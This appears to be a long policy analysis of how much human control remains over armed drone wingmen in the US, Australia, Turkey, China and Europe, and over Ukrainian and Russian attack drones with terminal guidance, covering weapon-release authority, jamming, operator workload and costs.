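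The person commanding a drone wingman can be on the ground or in a fighter. In February 2026 a ground operator commanded a YFQ-42A for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). In August the U.S. Air Force tried out portable command posts that airmen could set up near a war. Fighters first flew beside the wingmen that summer, but their pilots did not control the drones. That changed in October, when an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software flew the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

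Put together, these tests and Anduril's account of the July missile shot suggest that an attack goes roughly like this:

1. An operator gives the wingman a task, such as guarding a piece of sky.
2. The mission software works out the route, the formation and the manoeuvres, and the flight software flies them.
3. Sensors on the wingman or elsewhere detect an aircraft. The software receives a track, a moving record of the aircraft's position, speed and presumed identity.
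4. The operator orders the wingman to attack that track.
5. The software brings the wingman into position, passes the target's details to the missile and releases it.
6. The missile steers towards the target and, in the last part of its flight, finds it with its own radar.

A person therefore acts twice, at the beginning and at step 4. On the standard scale, the person is in the loop for the attack and mostly on the loop for the flying. A fighter pilot also gives up control of the missile after pressing the trigger, and the missile has worked this way for decades.

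The link could fail at any of these steps. A Reaper that loses its link flies a route its crew loaded beforehand, in the hope that the crew can regain contact. The Air Force's announcement of the July shot does not cover lost links for the wingmen, but it does limit what they may do. If only a person may decide to release a weapon, a wingman that loses contact before step 4 cannot start an attack. It could go home, circle, or carry on with a task that kills nobody, such as jamming a radar. Losing contact between steps 4 and 5 is harder to handle, because the operator has approved the attack but can no longer cancel it. The Air Force could let the approval expire after a few seconds or treat it as final. Letting it expire would be much safer, because aircraft change places quickly.

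### Software that has already flown fighters

None of this requires software to fly as well as a fighter pilot, but software is getting close. In 2020 DARPA held a tournament of simulated dogfights, in which a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The contest unfairly favored the program, which knew exactly where its opponent was and took head-on gun shots that pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision.

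DARPA and the Air Force then put programs of this kind into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 with flight controls that engineers can reprogram. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, they changed more than 100,000 lines of software. By the end, the X-62A was dogfighting an ordinary F-16 flown by a human pilot. It started from defensive positions, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the software off. DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights, but it did not say which jet won.

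In May and June 2025, the companies Saab and Helsing ran tests closer to modern air combat, in which opponents rarely see each other. Helsing's software flew a Gripen E fighter through long-range engagements and signalled to the safety pilot when to fire. The third flight was against a real jet.

The newest flights have no safety pilot. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, used its Hivemind software to fly several of the Air Force's wingmen in formation and through tactics for long-range air combat, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

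These flights are good evidence that software can handle steps 2 and 5. They provide little evidence that it can handle step 4, such as telling a bomber from an airliner, because everybody involved knew who the opponent was.

### When an approval is a real decision

After the July shot, the Air Force promised that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and said the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". But its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

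The two statements are compatible if the parameters are narrow. A pilot might order a wingman to attack one particular track within the next 30 seconds and leave the mechanics to the software. But a pilot might also order it to attack any fighter that enters a certain area in the next 20 minutes. The pilot would still have set the parameters, but no human would have picked the aircraft that the missile hits. The narrow order makes the wingman a semi-autonomous weapon, while the broad one comes close to making it autonomous. The promise seems to rule out the broad order, but the announcement does not specify how broad the parameters may be.

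Even a narrow order may not reflect a real decision if the operator has no good reason to give it. If the screen shows a red symbol marked "hostile", the operator needs to know which sensors produced the label, what confidence level the software assigned to it, and which friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. An F-22 pilot can sometimes check the label with the fighter's own radar, but an operator in a tent hundreds of miles away sees only what the network delivers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had little time, accepted the label and approved the attack, which killed the two men in the Tornado.

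The July and November shots could not test this, because the testers assign a digital target its identity. They did show that an order reaches the aircraft and that the missile leaves it properly.

Time is the next difficulty. Take two jets 40 km apart, flying towards each other at nine-tenths of the speed of sound. They will pass each other in about 75 seconds. A missile that averages three times the speed of sound, fired by one at the other, arrives in about 35. An operator who needs 15 seconds to look at a track and decide has enough time for one, and perhaps for two or three. An operator with eight tracks to judge does not. (The numbers are only illustrations, and many engagements would begin further apart.)

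A human pilot who hesitates may die, so there is strong pressure to shoot first. A drone wingman has no crew, so it can wait for an answer, and if it waits too long the Air Force loses only an aircraft. The wingman's low price makes that loss easier to accept. The benefit of having no crew disappears when the wingman is protecting a crewed fighter, because a slow decision may then kill the fighter's pilot.

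An operator's approval also has to reach the wingman by radio. The Air Force says that an operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", but no radio can guarantee that against a capable enemy. The effect of jamming depends on where the wingman is, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a wingman is 10 miles from its fighter and 100 miles from an equally powerful jammer, the fighter's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the jammer's. If the wingman flies 40 miles further forward, it is 50 miles from the fighter and 60 from the jammer, and the fighter's signal is only 1.4 times stronger. Directional antennas and jam-resistant signals would increase that advantage, and a stronger jammer would reduce it. Control is therefore weakest out in front, where wingmen are most useful because they can find the enemy before the enemy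 finds the pilots.

The Air Force could test whether operators really scrutinize attacks before approving them by feeding false tracks into an exercise, including some airliners or friendly jets labeled as hostile, and counting how often operators refuse to attack. If they almost never refuse, their approval is a formality. Recording how long each decision took and how many orders failed to arrive would also be useful.

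### How many wingmen one pilot can command

In the tests the Air Force has announced so far, a fighter pilot has commanded one drone wingman at a time. Plans call for more. Kendall started in 2023 with at least two per fighter, a ratio Kendall called "somewhat arbitrary", according to Janes' *Aiming high*. People have since suggested between three and eight, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, and the Air Force's current expectation is not clear.

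Researchers on robot control use a simple formula for the maximum number of drones one person can handle. If each order takes the operator a time *I*, and a drone can then manage alone for a time *N*, the limit is 1 + *N*/*I*. Suppose that on the way to the fight an order takes 20 seconds to give and lasts for 100. The limit is then six drones. In the fight, an order might take 15 seconds and be out of date 15 seconds later, which lowers the limit to two. A fighter pilot also has to fly the fighter, so the real number would be lower. Better autonomy raises the limit by increasing *N*. But if a person must approve every attack, better flying software doesn't shorten the time a proper approval takes.

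Experiments show a similar dependence on the task. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated cruise missiles to new targets in mid-flight. Each person managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which flew themselves. With 16, participants performed clearly worse on three measures and were clearly less aware of what was happening. Performance also dropped sharply once people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

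The participants sat at a desk, were in no danger and had no aircraft of their own to fly, so that result may be less encouraging for a ratio of eight to one than it sounds. In 2021, DARPA had one person supervise more than 100 small air and ground robots in a mock town. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues estimated the supervisor's workload from body sensors and found that it reached overload for only a few minutes at a time. But the robots were searching buildings, and the supervisor did not have to decide every few seconds whether to kill someone.

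Neither experiment settles the matter for fighter pilots. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's buying office, warned in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" from connected drones. He proposes making the choice of what to shoot "largely intuitive", as simple as using a phone.

A clear display would surely help, but it can also make a decision easy by leaving out the reasons for doubt. If the screen shows a single target with a single button, the pilot can decide in a second or two, but with very little information. Bartlett mentioned a more basic worry about Emerald Flag, which is whether the "target" button works properly.

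### Will the arrangement last?

There is a good case for the present division of labour. Software handles what it does best, such as flying precisely and reacting quickly, while a person decides whether to attack, which depends on context. Human approval adds only seconds to a long-range engagement, most of which is spent getting into position. If the wingman attacks the wrong aircraft, the person who gave the order can be identified. Nearby pilots also have a personal interest in a human check, since the wingman could mistake their jets for enemy aircraft.

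Several pressures push the other way, and one is enemy AI. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports that experts at an Air Force conference in September 2026 warned of fast and reckless enemy AI that might not operate under the same oversight. If enemy drones fire without human approval, they gain a head start each time a US drone has to wait for it. Seconds matter less at long range, and the side with better sensors and missiles can tolerate losing a few, so the argument is strong against an equal opponent but weaker for an air force with those advantages.

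Jamming may be the more serious threat. Under the present rule, an enemy who cuts the link also stops the wingman from using its weapons, so there is a strong incentive to jam. The Air Force can build better radios, keep the wingmen closer to the fighters and lose some of their value, or let operators approve more in advance so that a wingman out of contact still has permission to fight. A commander who is losing aircraft would find each expansion of advance approval reasonable, partly because a person would still have approved some part of what the wingman does.

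Letting the wingmen fire without waiting for an approval would take very little engineering. They can already receive a track, get into position and run the firing sequence, so the change would be one of software and policy, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would apply to it. The Air Force deliberately chose software that it can update without redesigning the aircraft. Its contracts also tie part of the licence fee to feedback from operators. That is a sensible way to get software that works, but overloaded pilots may give the highest ratings to the program that interrupts them least.

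The pressure is likely to grow as each pilot controls more wingmen. With one wingman per pilot and a good radio link, which is roughly what the Air Force has tested so far, it can keep its promise quite easily. With six per pilot under heavy jamming, it would have to leave missiles unfired or accept much less meaningful approvals. Its choice would probably depend on how willing it is to lose drones. If they really are cheap enough to lose, it can bring them home with their missiles when nobody can approve a shot, or accept losing some that waited too long. That restraint would be expensive if each drone cost nearly $30 million.

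## Drone wingmen in Australia, Turkey, China and Europe

The US Air Force took advantage of having no pilot to build jets much smaller than a fighter, but other countries have chosen differently. Turkey's uncrewed jet is almost as long as an F-16, and China's best-known one is a stealthy flying wing. Australia's is nearly twice the length Blue Force gave for the Fury.

| Aircraft | Size | First flight | Status in early December 2026 |
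|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | 11.7 m long | 2021 | Eight test aircraft, ten newer ones ordered |
| Kizilelma (Turkey) | 14.7 m long, up to 8.5 tonnes | 2022 | Three delivered |
| GJ-11 (China) | Wingspan about 14 m, by outside estimates | 2013, as a prototype | Reportedly in service |
| nEUROn (France and partners) | Wingspan 12.5 m, about 7 tonnes | 2012 | A single demonstrator |

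### Australia's 10% target

Boeing's Australian subsidiary developed the Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force. The government wants each one to cost 10% as much as a crewed combat aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). If the comparison is with an F-35A at about US$83 million, that is US$8.3 million, or roughly A$12 million. The American goal was less ambitious, at a third of the cost of a crewed aircraft.

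Arthur (2026), in *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*, puts Australia's December 2025 contract at A$754 million for seven aircraft. That averages A$108 million each, close to the price of an F-35A. The average is not a unit price, however, because the contract includes development: six of the aircraft are Block 2, but the seventh is the first Block 3, a new version with an internal weapons bay. The A$1.4 billion reported in Army Recognition's *Australia approves first acquisition of six MQ-28A unmanned combat aircraft for $1.4bn* (2025) suggests an even higher price per aircraft, but it also pays for sensors, control systems and ground infrastructure.

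Total spending may be a better guide. The government had put in A$1 billion by September 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025). If the A$1.4 billion comes on top of that, Australia will have committed A$2.4 billion for 18 aircraft. Even if every later Ghost Bat met the target of A$12 million, Australia would have to buy about 160 more before the average cost per aircraft fell to A$24 million, twice the target.

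Pat Conroy, Australia's minister for defence industry, hopes for at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. Australia has about 100 crewed combat jets, so the ratio implies about 300 drones, though they need not all be Ghost Bats. Australian Aviation's *Government pledges $34bn+ to RAAF over next 10 years* gives a budget of A$6.1 billion to A$8.1 billion for uncrewed aircraft over the decade. That is A$20 million to A$27 million for each of the 300, including development, so Australia can afford the ratio only if the price falls close to the target price. The air force expects to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028.

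Boeing says it is "really, really comfortable" with the affordability of the aircraft, which it is trying to sell. The Air and Space Power Centre (2025), the Australian air force's own think tank, is more doubtful. Removing the pilot does not make the engine, sensors or missiles cheaper, and the centre puts the engine at about US$1 million, which would be an eighth of the target price. It adds that sensors and missiles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, if not millions.

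Australia will pay for the Ghost Bat in addition to its crewed jets, so the drone will not save it the cost of a fighter. Glen Ferguson, who runs the programme at Boeing, says that such drones are "not replacement aircraft".

### Turkey's uncrewed fighter

By contrast, Turkey's uncrewed fighter jet, the Kizilelma, grew out of efforts to depend less on foreign suppliers, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026). The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 and imposed sanctions on its arms-buying agency in 2020. The Kizilelma's maker, Baykar, was previously known for slow propeller drones.

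Baykar published concept images of the Kızılelma in July 2021, put the aircraft on the production line in March 2022 and flew it that December, according to Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi*. A company that doesn't have to certify an ejection seat or risk a test pilot can probably reach a first flight sooner, but Baykar took almost four more years to make the jet fit for service.

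Baykar designed the Kizilelma to attack air and ground targets and to carry up to 1,500 kg of equipment and weapons. By comparison, the Ghost Bat's planned internal bay will hold one medium-range missile or two small bombs. The Kizilelma weighs up to 8.5 tonnes, about as much as the drones that did a crewed fighter's job in Kuhnert and colleagues' design exercise.

Baykar handed over the first three Kızılelma jets on 19 November 2026, after 600 test and training sorties by its own count. President Erdoğan confirmed that they had joined the armed forces, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*, so the delivery is well established. Baykar's claim that this is the world's first uncrewed fighter to enter service is less certain, because China may have put one into service a year earlier. The claim might still hold if China's GJ-11 counts as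 a bomber rather than a fighter.

The newspaper's account of the handover gives no price. *Kizilelma* (Δημητράτος, 2026) reports that Baykar wants to build 100 Kizilelmas a year, along with 10,000 to 50,000 small, low-cost one-way attack drones, so the company evidently has other products in mind for the cheap end of the market. Three Kizilelmas are in service, so losing one would cut the fleet by a third, whatever the aircraft cost.

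### What China has shown, flown and fielded

China displayed several uncrewed jets at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025, and Australian journalists took some of them to be loyal wingmen. An observer who sees a drone on the back of a lorry can conclude that somebody has built an airframe or a good model of one, but can't assess its engines or software or tell whether it has flown.

The evidence for the GJ-11 is better. A prototype flew in 2013, the aircraft appeared in a parade in 2019, and in November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of one flying with a crewed J-20 stealth fighter. The GJ-11 almost certainly flies, but the air force has an interest in making it look capable, and flying in formation for a camera is much easier than fighting together.

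Al-Monitor reports that China put the GJ-11 into service in 2025, but mentions this only in passing in an article about Turkey, without naming a unit or a number of aircraft. The claim is probably right, but it doesn't show that China has a working fleet of drone wingmen, or that the newer types in the parade are as far along.

The GJ-11 is a large uncrewed stealth aircraft. Stealth is expensive with or without a pilot, so an uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily cheap.

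### Europe's long head start

The nEUROn, Europe's best-known uncrewed combat jet, is also one of its oldest. The French company Dassault led its development, with partners in Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland. It first flew in December 2012 and later dropped a bomb in tests. The partners built only one and never meant to put it into production. In 2024 France announced a successor, intended to fly with its Rafale fighters in the 2030s.

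A stealth demonstrator flew fourteen years ago but has yet to lead to a squadron, which suggests that removing the pilot was never the main obstacle. Governments also had to decide what the aircraft was for and pay for it. Some may now buy from abroad. Boeing is working with the German arms company Rheinmetall on the Ghost Bat and is flying it from a US Navy base in California partly to promote exports, according to The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Now Flying Over The Pacific From U.S. Navy Base*.

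### Two missile shots, nine days apart at most

At the end of November 2025, a Kizilelma destroyed a jet-powered target drone with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish radar-guided missile. Baykar said the aircraft's own radar had found and tracked the target. It is less clear who gave the order to fire, but it was probably a person at a ground station, because that is how crews fly Baykar's earlier drones.

The Australians followed on 8 December at the Woomera range in South Australia. Their target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet drone. Boeing (2025) describes the engagement in some detail:

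1. The Ghost Bat, a crewed Super Hornet fighter and a crewed E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft took off from separate places.
2. An operator in the E-7A took charge of the Ghost Bat.
3. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data.
4. The Ghost Bat moved into position.
5. The E-7A authorised the attack, and the Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 and destroyed the target.

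Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". "Autonomous" describes step 4, but people in one crewed aircraft found the target and a person in another approved the attack. The Ghost Bat was therefore at most a semi-autonomous weapon under the definitions that matter for the use of force. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports four human commands in total. That is very few for flying an aircraft, but it is enough for a person to decide whether to shoot, provided that one of the four commands is a real decision.

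Boeing also said it was the first time an autonomous aircraft had completed such an engagement "with an AIM-120 missile". The claim depends on specifying the missile, because the Kizilelma had already hit a target with a different one, as The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* points out.

If Baykar's account is accurate, the Turkish aircraft depended less on others to find its target. The Australian arrangement has an advantage for human control, because an E-7A operator has a powerful radar and no aircraft to fly, and so has more time and more independent information than a fighter pilot would. One such operator has controlled two live Ghost Bats and a simulated third at once. But the arrangement puts crews back in the air. Losing an E-7A would be far worse than losing a fighter, so it has to stay well behind the drones, which lengthens the radio link to them.

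In both tests, as in the American ones, nobody had to work out whether the target was hostile.

The Ghost Bat has since dropped a bomb on a ground target. This time a Boeing employee at a ground station authorised the strike, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026). That is fairly normal in a company's test and doesn't show who would authorise strikes in a war.

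### Who may release a weapon

Australia's public policy does not reserve the decision to fire for a person, whereas the US Air Force has promised to do so for its wingmen. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, answerable for what an AI system does. That officer must also ensure that the system has an appropriate "control model". The policy's examples include a human in the loop, a human on the loop and "Machine-Machine-Teaming", but it does not require any particular one. New weapons must also pass a legal review.

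So the policy guarantees that somebody will be accountable for an attack, but not that anybody will approve it beforehand. The Accountable Officer may be the official who manages the whole programme, not someone operating the aircraft. Australia could comply with the policy and still let a Ghost Bat choose its own targets within an area, if the lawyers agreed and the officer accepted the risk.

Some Australians expect looser human control than in the missile test. *Air-to-air shot a momentous step forward for the Ghost Bat*, an analyst's article in The Strategist, foresees armed Ghost Bats flying ahead of the crewed aircraft, with humans on the loop but not in it "as remote pilots". That rules out steering the aircraft by hand, but leaves open whether a person would still approve every shot.

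The European statements are just as open to interpretation. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO refers to appropriate levels of judgement and care. In 2019 Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. That leaves room for machines with considerable but not full autonomy.

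As a NATO member, Turkey has endorsed the alliance's principles, which do not specify who may launch a missile from a Kizilelma. China has called for weapons to remain under human control, mostly in papers for the UN, but in terms too general to give much indication of who would release a bomb from a GJ-11. These commitments are not enough to determine whether either country's practice is stricter or looser than Australia's.

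### Competition and human control

These governments and companies compete with one another. In September 2025, two days after the parade in Beijing, Conroy said that Australia was "years ahead of other countries". When a journalist asked how he could know that without knowing what the Chinese drones could do, Conroy hinted at confidential briefings, but Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the air force, said that the militaries concerned had not yet offered any such briefings. Conroy's claim was probably salesmanship, since Australia was looking for export customers at the time.

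Competition seems to speed up the work. After Boeing lost the first American wingman contract to Anduril and General Atomics, it and its partners prepared the missile shot in under eight months. The Ghost Bat has since flown in an American-led exercise in the Pacific, which *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise* (Novelly, 2026) describes as a first step for Boeing.

There is much less evidence that competition loosens human control. The clearest sign would be a government that dropped a requirement for human approval and cited a rival as the reason. The Australian policy is permissive and describes AI as part of "strategic competition", but it also says it implements international commitments from 2023 and 2024. Nothing in it relaxes an earlier, stricter rule. In both of the Ghost Bat's weapon tests, a person authorised the attack.

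The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* makes the strongest case for worry. It argues that faster AI-assisted warnings could leave too little time for diplomacy in a crisis over Taiwan, and that the government should require software to wait for human review at certain points. This is a serious warning about what may happen, but it concerns the advice leaders receive, not a drone's permission to fire.

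Boeing advertises the Ghost Bat's autonomy and, in the same announcements, promises to keep "humans firmly in control", presumably because its customers want both. Australia also wants its drones to be interchangeable with American ones. If the two air forces fly them together, they will have to agree on who can authorise a shot, and the American promise might then hold Australian aircraft to a stricter rule than Australia's own policy does. They could also settle on the looser rule, particularly if jamming made the stricter one hard to follow.

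## Ukraine's short-range attack drones

The war in Ukraine is the best place to see what happens to human control when an enemy tries to cut an expendable aircraft's radio link. Air forces have tested drone wingmen in empty airspace against known targets, but the armies in Ukraine fly in crowded airspace and have to work out who the target is. They also jam each other's radios every day, and most of their drones cost a few hundred dollars.

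The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a quadcopter carrying explosives. The operator watches its camera feed through video goggles and flies the drone into the target by hand.

### Cheap, numerous and mostly wasted

A radio-controlled FPV drone costs from about $350, according to the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian newspaper. ISW, an American think tank, estimates that Russia made around two million of them in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Outsiders depend on governments and companies for production figures, and both have an incentive to report high numbers.

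An army loses an FPV drone whether or not it hits its target, so the number that fail is more informative than the total lost. In *Drone Wars*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat says that only about 30% of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences. If Ukraine had launched all three million of its 2025 drones and 70% had failed, it would have wasted 2.1 million. At $350 each, those drones would have cost about as much as nine F-35As.

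Most estimates attribute 70 to 80% of casualties to drones. The Kyiv Independent says around 80%, and Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, says 70–80%. It is hard to find out who did the counting. One traceable figure comes from Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio warfare expert who works closely with the army. ISW reported in August 2025 that, according to Beskrestnov, FPV drone attacks along highways caused 70% of the injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. The data came from one unnamed medical facility in the Pokrovsk area.

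General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, says his country's count of Russian casualties includes only strikes that drones filmed or that troops on the ground recorded, according to Forces News, a British military news service. He points out that this leaves out soldiers killed inside buildings and bunkers. The count probably also overstates drones' share of the casualties, because drones film their own attacks, unlike artillery shells. Ukraine also has an interest in showing its allies that the drones they help pay for are effective.

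Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, field researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, gave a slightly lower figure for equipment in early 2025. They credited small drones with 60 to 70% of the Russian systems that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Even if all these figures were off by ten points, drones would still be the main weapon of the war.

### Why the link breaks near the target

An FPV drone sends video to its operator by radio, and the operator sends steering commands back. Bondar's interviewees described delays of two to three seconds. In that time a lorry travelling at 64 km/h moves 36 to 53 metres, so the operator is steering towards a place it has already left.

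Terrain makes this problem worse when a drone descends to attack. High in the air, the drone usually has a clear line to its operator, but closer to the ground a hill or a row of buildings may block the signal. A second drone can relay the signal from above, if the unit has one to spare.

Jamming is also strongest at the end of the flight, near the target, because Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 200 metres from a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter, the jammer's signal reaches it 2,500 times stronger than the operator's. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

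The American company Skydio sent Ukraine surveillance drones that could not change frequency, and after Russian jammers defeated them, it designed a new model that resists jamming. An army can justify the expense of a better radio on a drone that it expects to get back, but an FPV drone flies only once, and a protected radio would probably cost more than the rest of the aircraft.

Software is much cheaper. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, charges about $50 to $100 for a camera and small computer that can steer an FPV drone through its final approach. That adds 14 to 29% to the price of a $350 drone.

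Armies could also do without either and let the drone crash when the link fails. The drone is easy to give up because it has no crew and costs $350, far less than a wingman, but a commander cares much more about the target. If a vehicle full of soldiers is about to reach a trench and the attack fails, the people in the trench may die. The drone's low price also rules out the radio that would have kept a person in control.

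### Handing over the last kilometre

Ukrainians call final-approach guidance "last-mile navigation". With VGI-9, which manufacturers describe as one of the most widely used systems, the operator flies the drone to the area by hand and watches a display of how badly the enemy is jamming the signal. If the link gets worse, the operator can tell the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The operator then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. After that, the software steers the drone, following the target from one video frame to the next and correcting the flight to stay on course.

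The attack goes ahead even if the link fails, but while the link lasts, the operator can still make small adjustments, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

A person has chosen the target, so the drone fits the usual definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. That choice becomes less reliable as more time passes before the strike. At 100 km/h a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, and little can change in that time. But Bondar reports that the range at which software can recognise and lock on to a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. At the same speed, a drone takes 36 seconds to fly 1 km and 72 seconds to fly 2 km. In 72 seconds a soldier can surrender, or a car can pull up next to the target.

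The software can also follow the wrong thing. Bondar's April 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the simplest kind, used on the Molniya, a small Russian aeroplane made of foam and plywood. Once the operator has locked on, the software tracks a moving object that contrasts with its background, without classifying it as a tank or a bus. If the target passes behind smoke or trees and another high-contrast object comes out, the software could plausibly follow that instead.

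More advanced software classifies objects but makes different mistakes. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns to fool it. Recognising a type of object also does not establish whether it is a lawful target. ZIR, a Ukrainian system, can identify infantry, artillery and tanks, but its target types also include civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers at the front often drive these, as do local residents, and the vehicles look the same in an image.

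Recognition software also changes what the operator does. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, an October 2026 report by Мартищенко for the broadcaster Radio Svoboda, a soldier praises a system that sees a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square, when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who approves the square may have no more to check it against than a wingman's operator looking at a red symbol.

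### How much the software helps

Bondar's 2025 study reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These numbers come from interviews, and people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were right, but nobody appears to have run a trial. Kirichenko gives a much higher starting rate, 30–50%, and a similar final one, about 80%.

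Pilot skill may explain the different starting points. Operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very good pilots manage only 30 to 50%. Watling and Reynolds found that 20 to 40% of Ukrainian FPV drones reached their targets, depending on the pilots and the part of the front. On these figures, guidance makes an ordinary pilot about five times as likely to hit and a good one about twice as likely.

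The money follows from the hit rates, taking $350 for a plain drone and $450 for one with the more expensive guidance module:

| | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | 10–20% | 5–10 | $1,750–3,500 |
| Skilled pilot, no guidance | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | $700–1,170 |
| Any pilot, with guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | $560–640 |

The 70–80% figure is probably too high. Some of the people who supplied it sell the software. The study also summarises the gain as "three to four times", but its own figures show a fivefold increase, from 15% to 75%, so the calculations don't seem to have been very careful. A "hit" means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. If the rate counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, it also leaves out those that jammers brought down on the way.

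An army that doubts the figure may still want the software. A $100 module on a $350 drone pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by 29%, say from 30% to 39%, and even a much smaller gain than the one claimed would exceed that.

Ukraine's armed forces say their drones hit 107,000 targets in December 2025, Forces News reports. Ukraine produced an average of about 250,000 FPV drones a month that year. If it used a full month's production in December, its hit rate was roughly 43%, which skilled pilots can achieve without guidance but ordinary pilots cannot. This could mean that guidance had spread widely, but the total also includes hits by larger, reusable drones that drop bombs, and the armed forces were assessing their own performance.

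Adoption has been fast. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of that year's production. Tugendhat writes that half of the drones it bought in 2025 were "intended" to have some form of AI guidance, which doesn't establish how many had guidance that worked. In Russia, every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic guidance. The first ones reportedly cost about $300, and the later version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, an older attack drone that costs around $50,000.

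### A cable instead of software

Fibre-optic drones offer another way to beat jamming. Each drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the video and steering commands, so there is no radio signal for jammers to disrupt or hills to block. The operator can watch the target and steer until impact, and can still turn the drone away in the last second.

ISW credits fibre-optic drones with much of Russia's success in controlling Ukrainian supply roads in 2025. It reports that by early 2026 Russian units were also landing the drones beside roads for ambushes, leaving them there until an operator saw a vehicle coming.

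So jamming does not force an army to hand the final approach to software. It forces a choice between two remedies, and the choice depends heavily on price. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50 km spool of fibre has gone up from about $300 to $2,500. At the old price, a $350 drone with a spool cost $650, only $200 more than one with a $100 guidance module. At the new price it costs $2,850, and keeping a person in control to the end costs an extra $2,400 per drone. (Shorter spools should cost less, and many targets are much nearer than 50 km.)

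The cable is also heavy, which reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. Most of it comes from China, which has banned the sale of key drone parts to Ukraine. Ukraine relies on fibre less than Russia does, and supply is probably part of the reason.

Human control does not guarantee that civilians are spared, even when a fibre-optic link gives the operator a clear picture. The operator should be able to tell a soldier from a civilian, as ISW says of FPV drones in general, but must also choose to spare the civilian. Russian operators in southern Ukraine have hit people who were clearly civilians so often that the practice has become known as a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Human control does at least leave a person whom a court could try.

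### Drones that choose their own targets

With final-approach guidance, software finishes an attack that a person began. The Russian V2U is the best-documented example in this war of a drone that instead finds and picks its own target. It is a small propeller aircraft with a warhead of about 3 kg and a range of 40 to 60 km. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia has "likely" used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon.

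The best evidence comes from the wreckage of V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in 2025. Those recovered in June and July contained modems for mobile phone networks, through which an operator could have controlled them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have approved their attacks or called them off. They carried a powerful American-designed AI processor, and the software reportedly includes a neural network trained to recognise objects in images, which the drone could use to pick a target.

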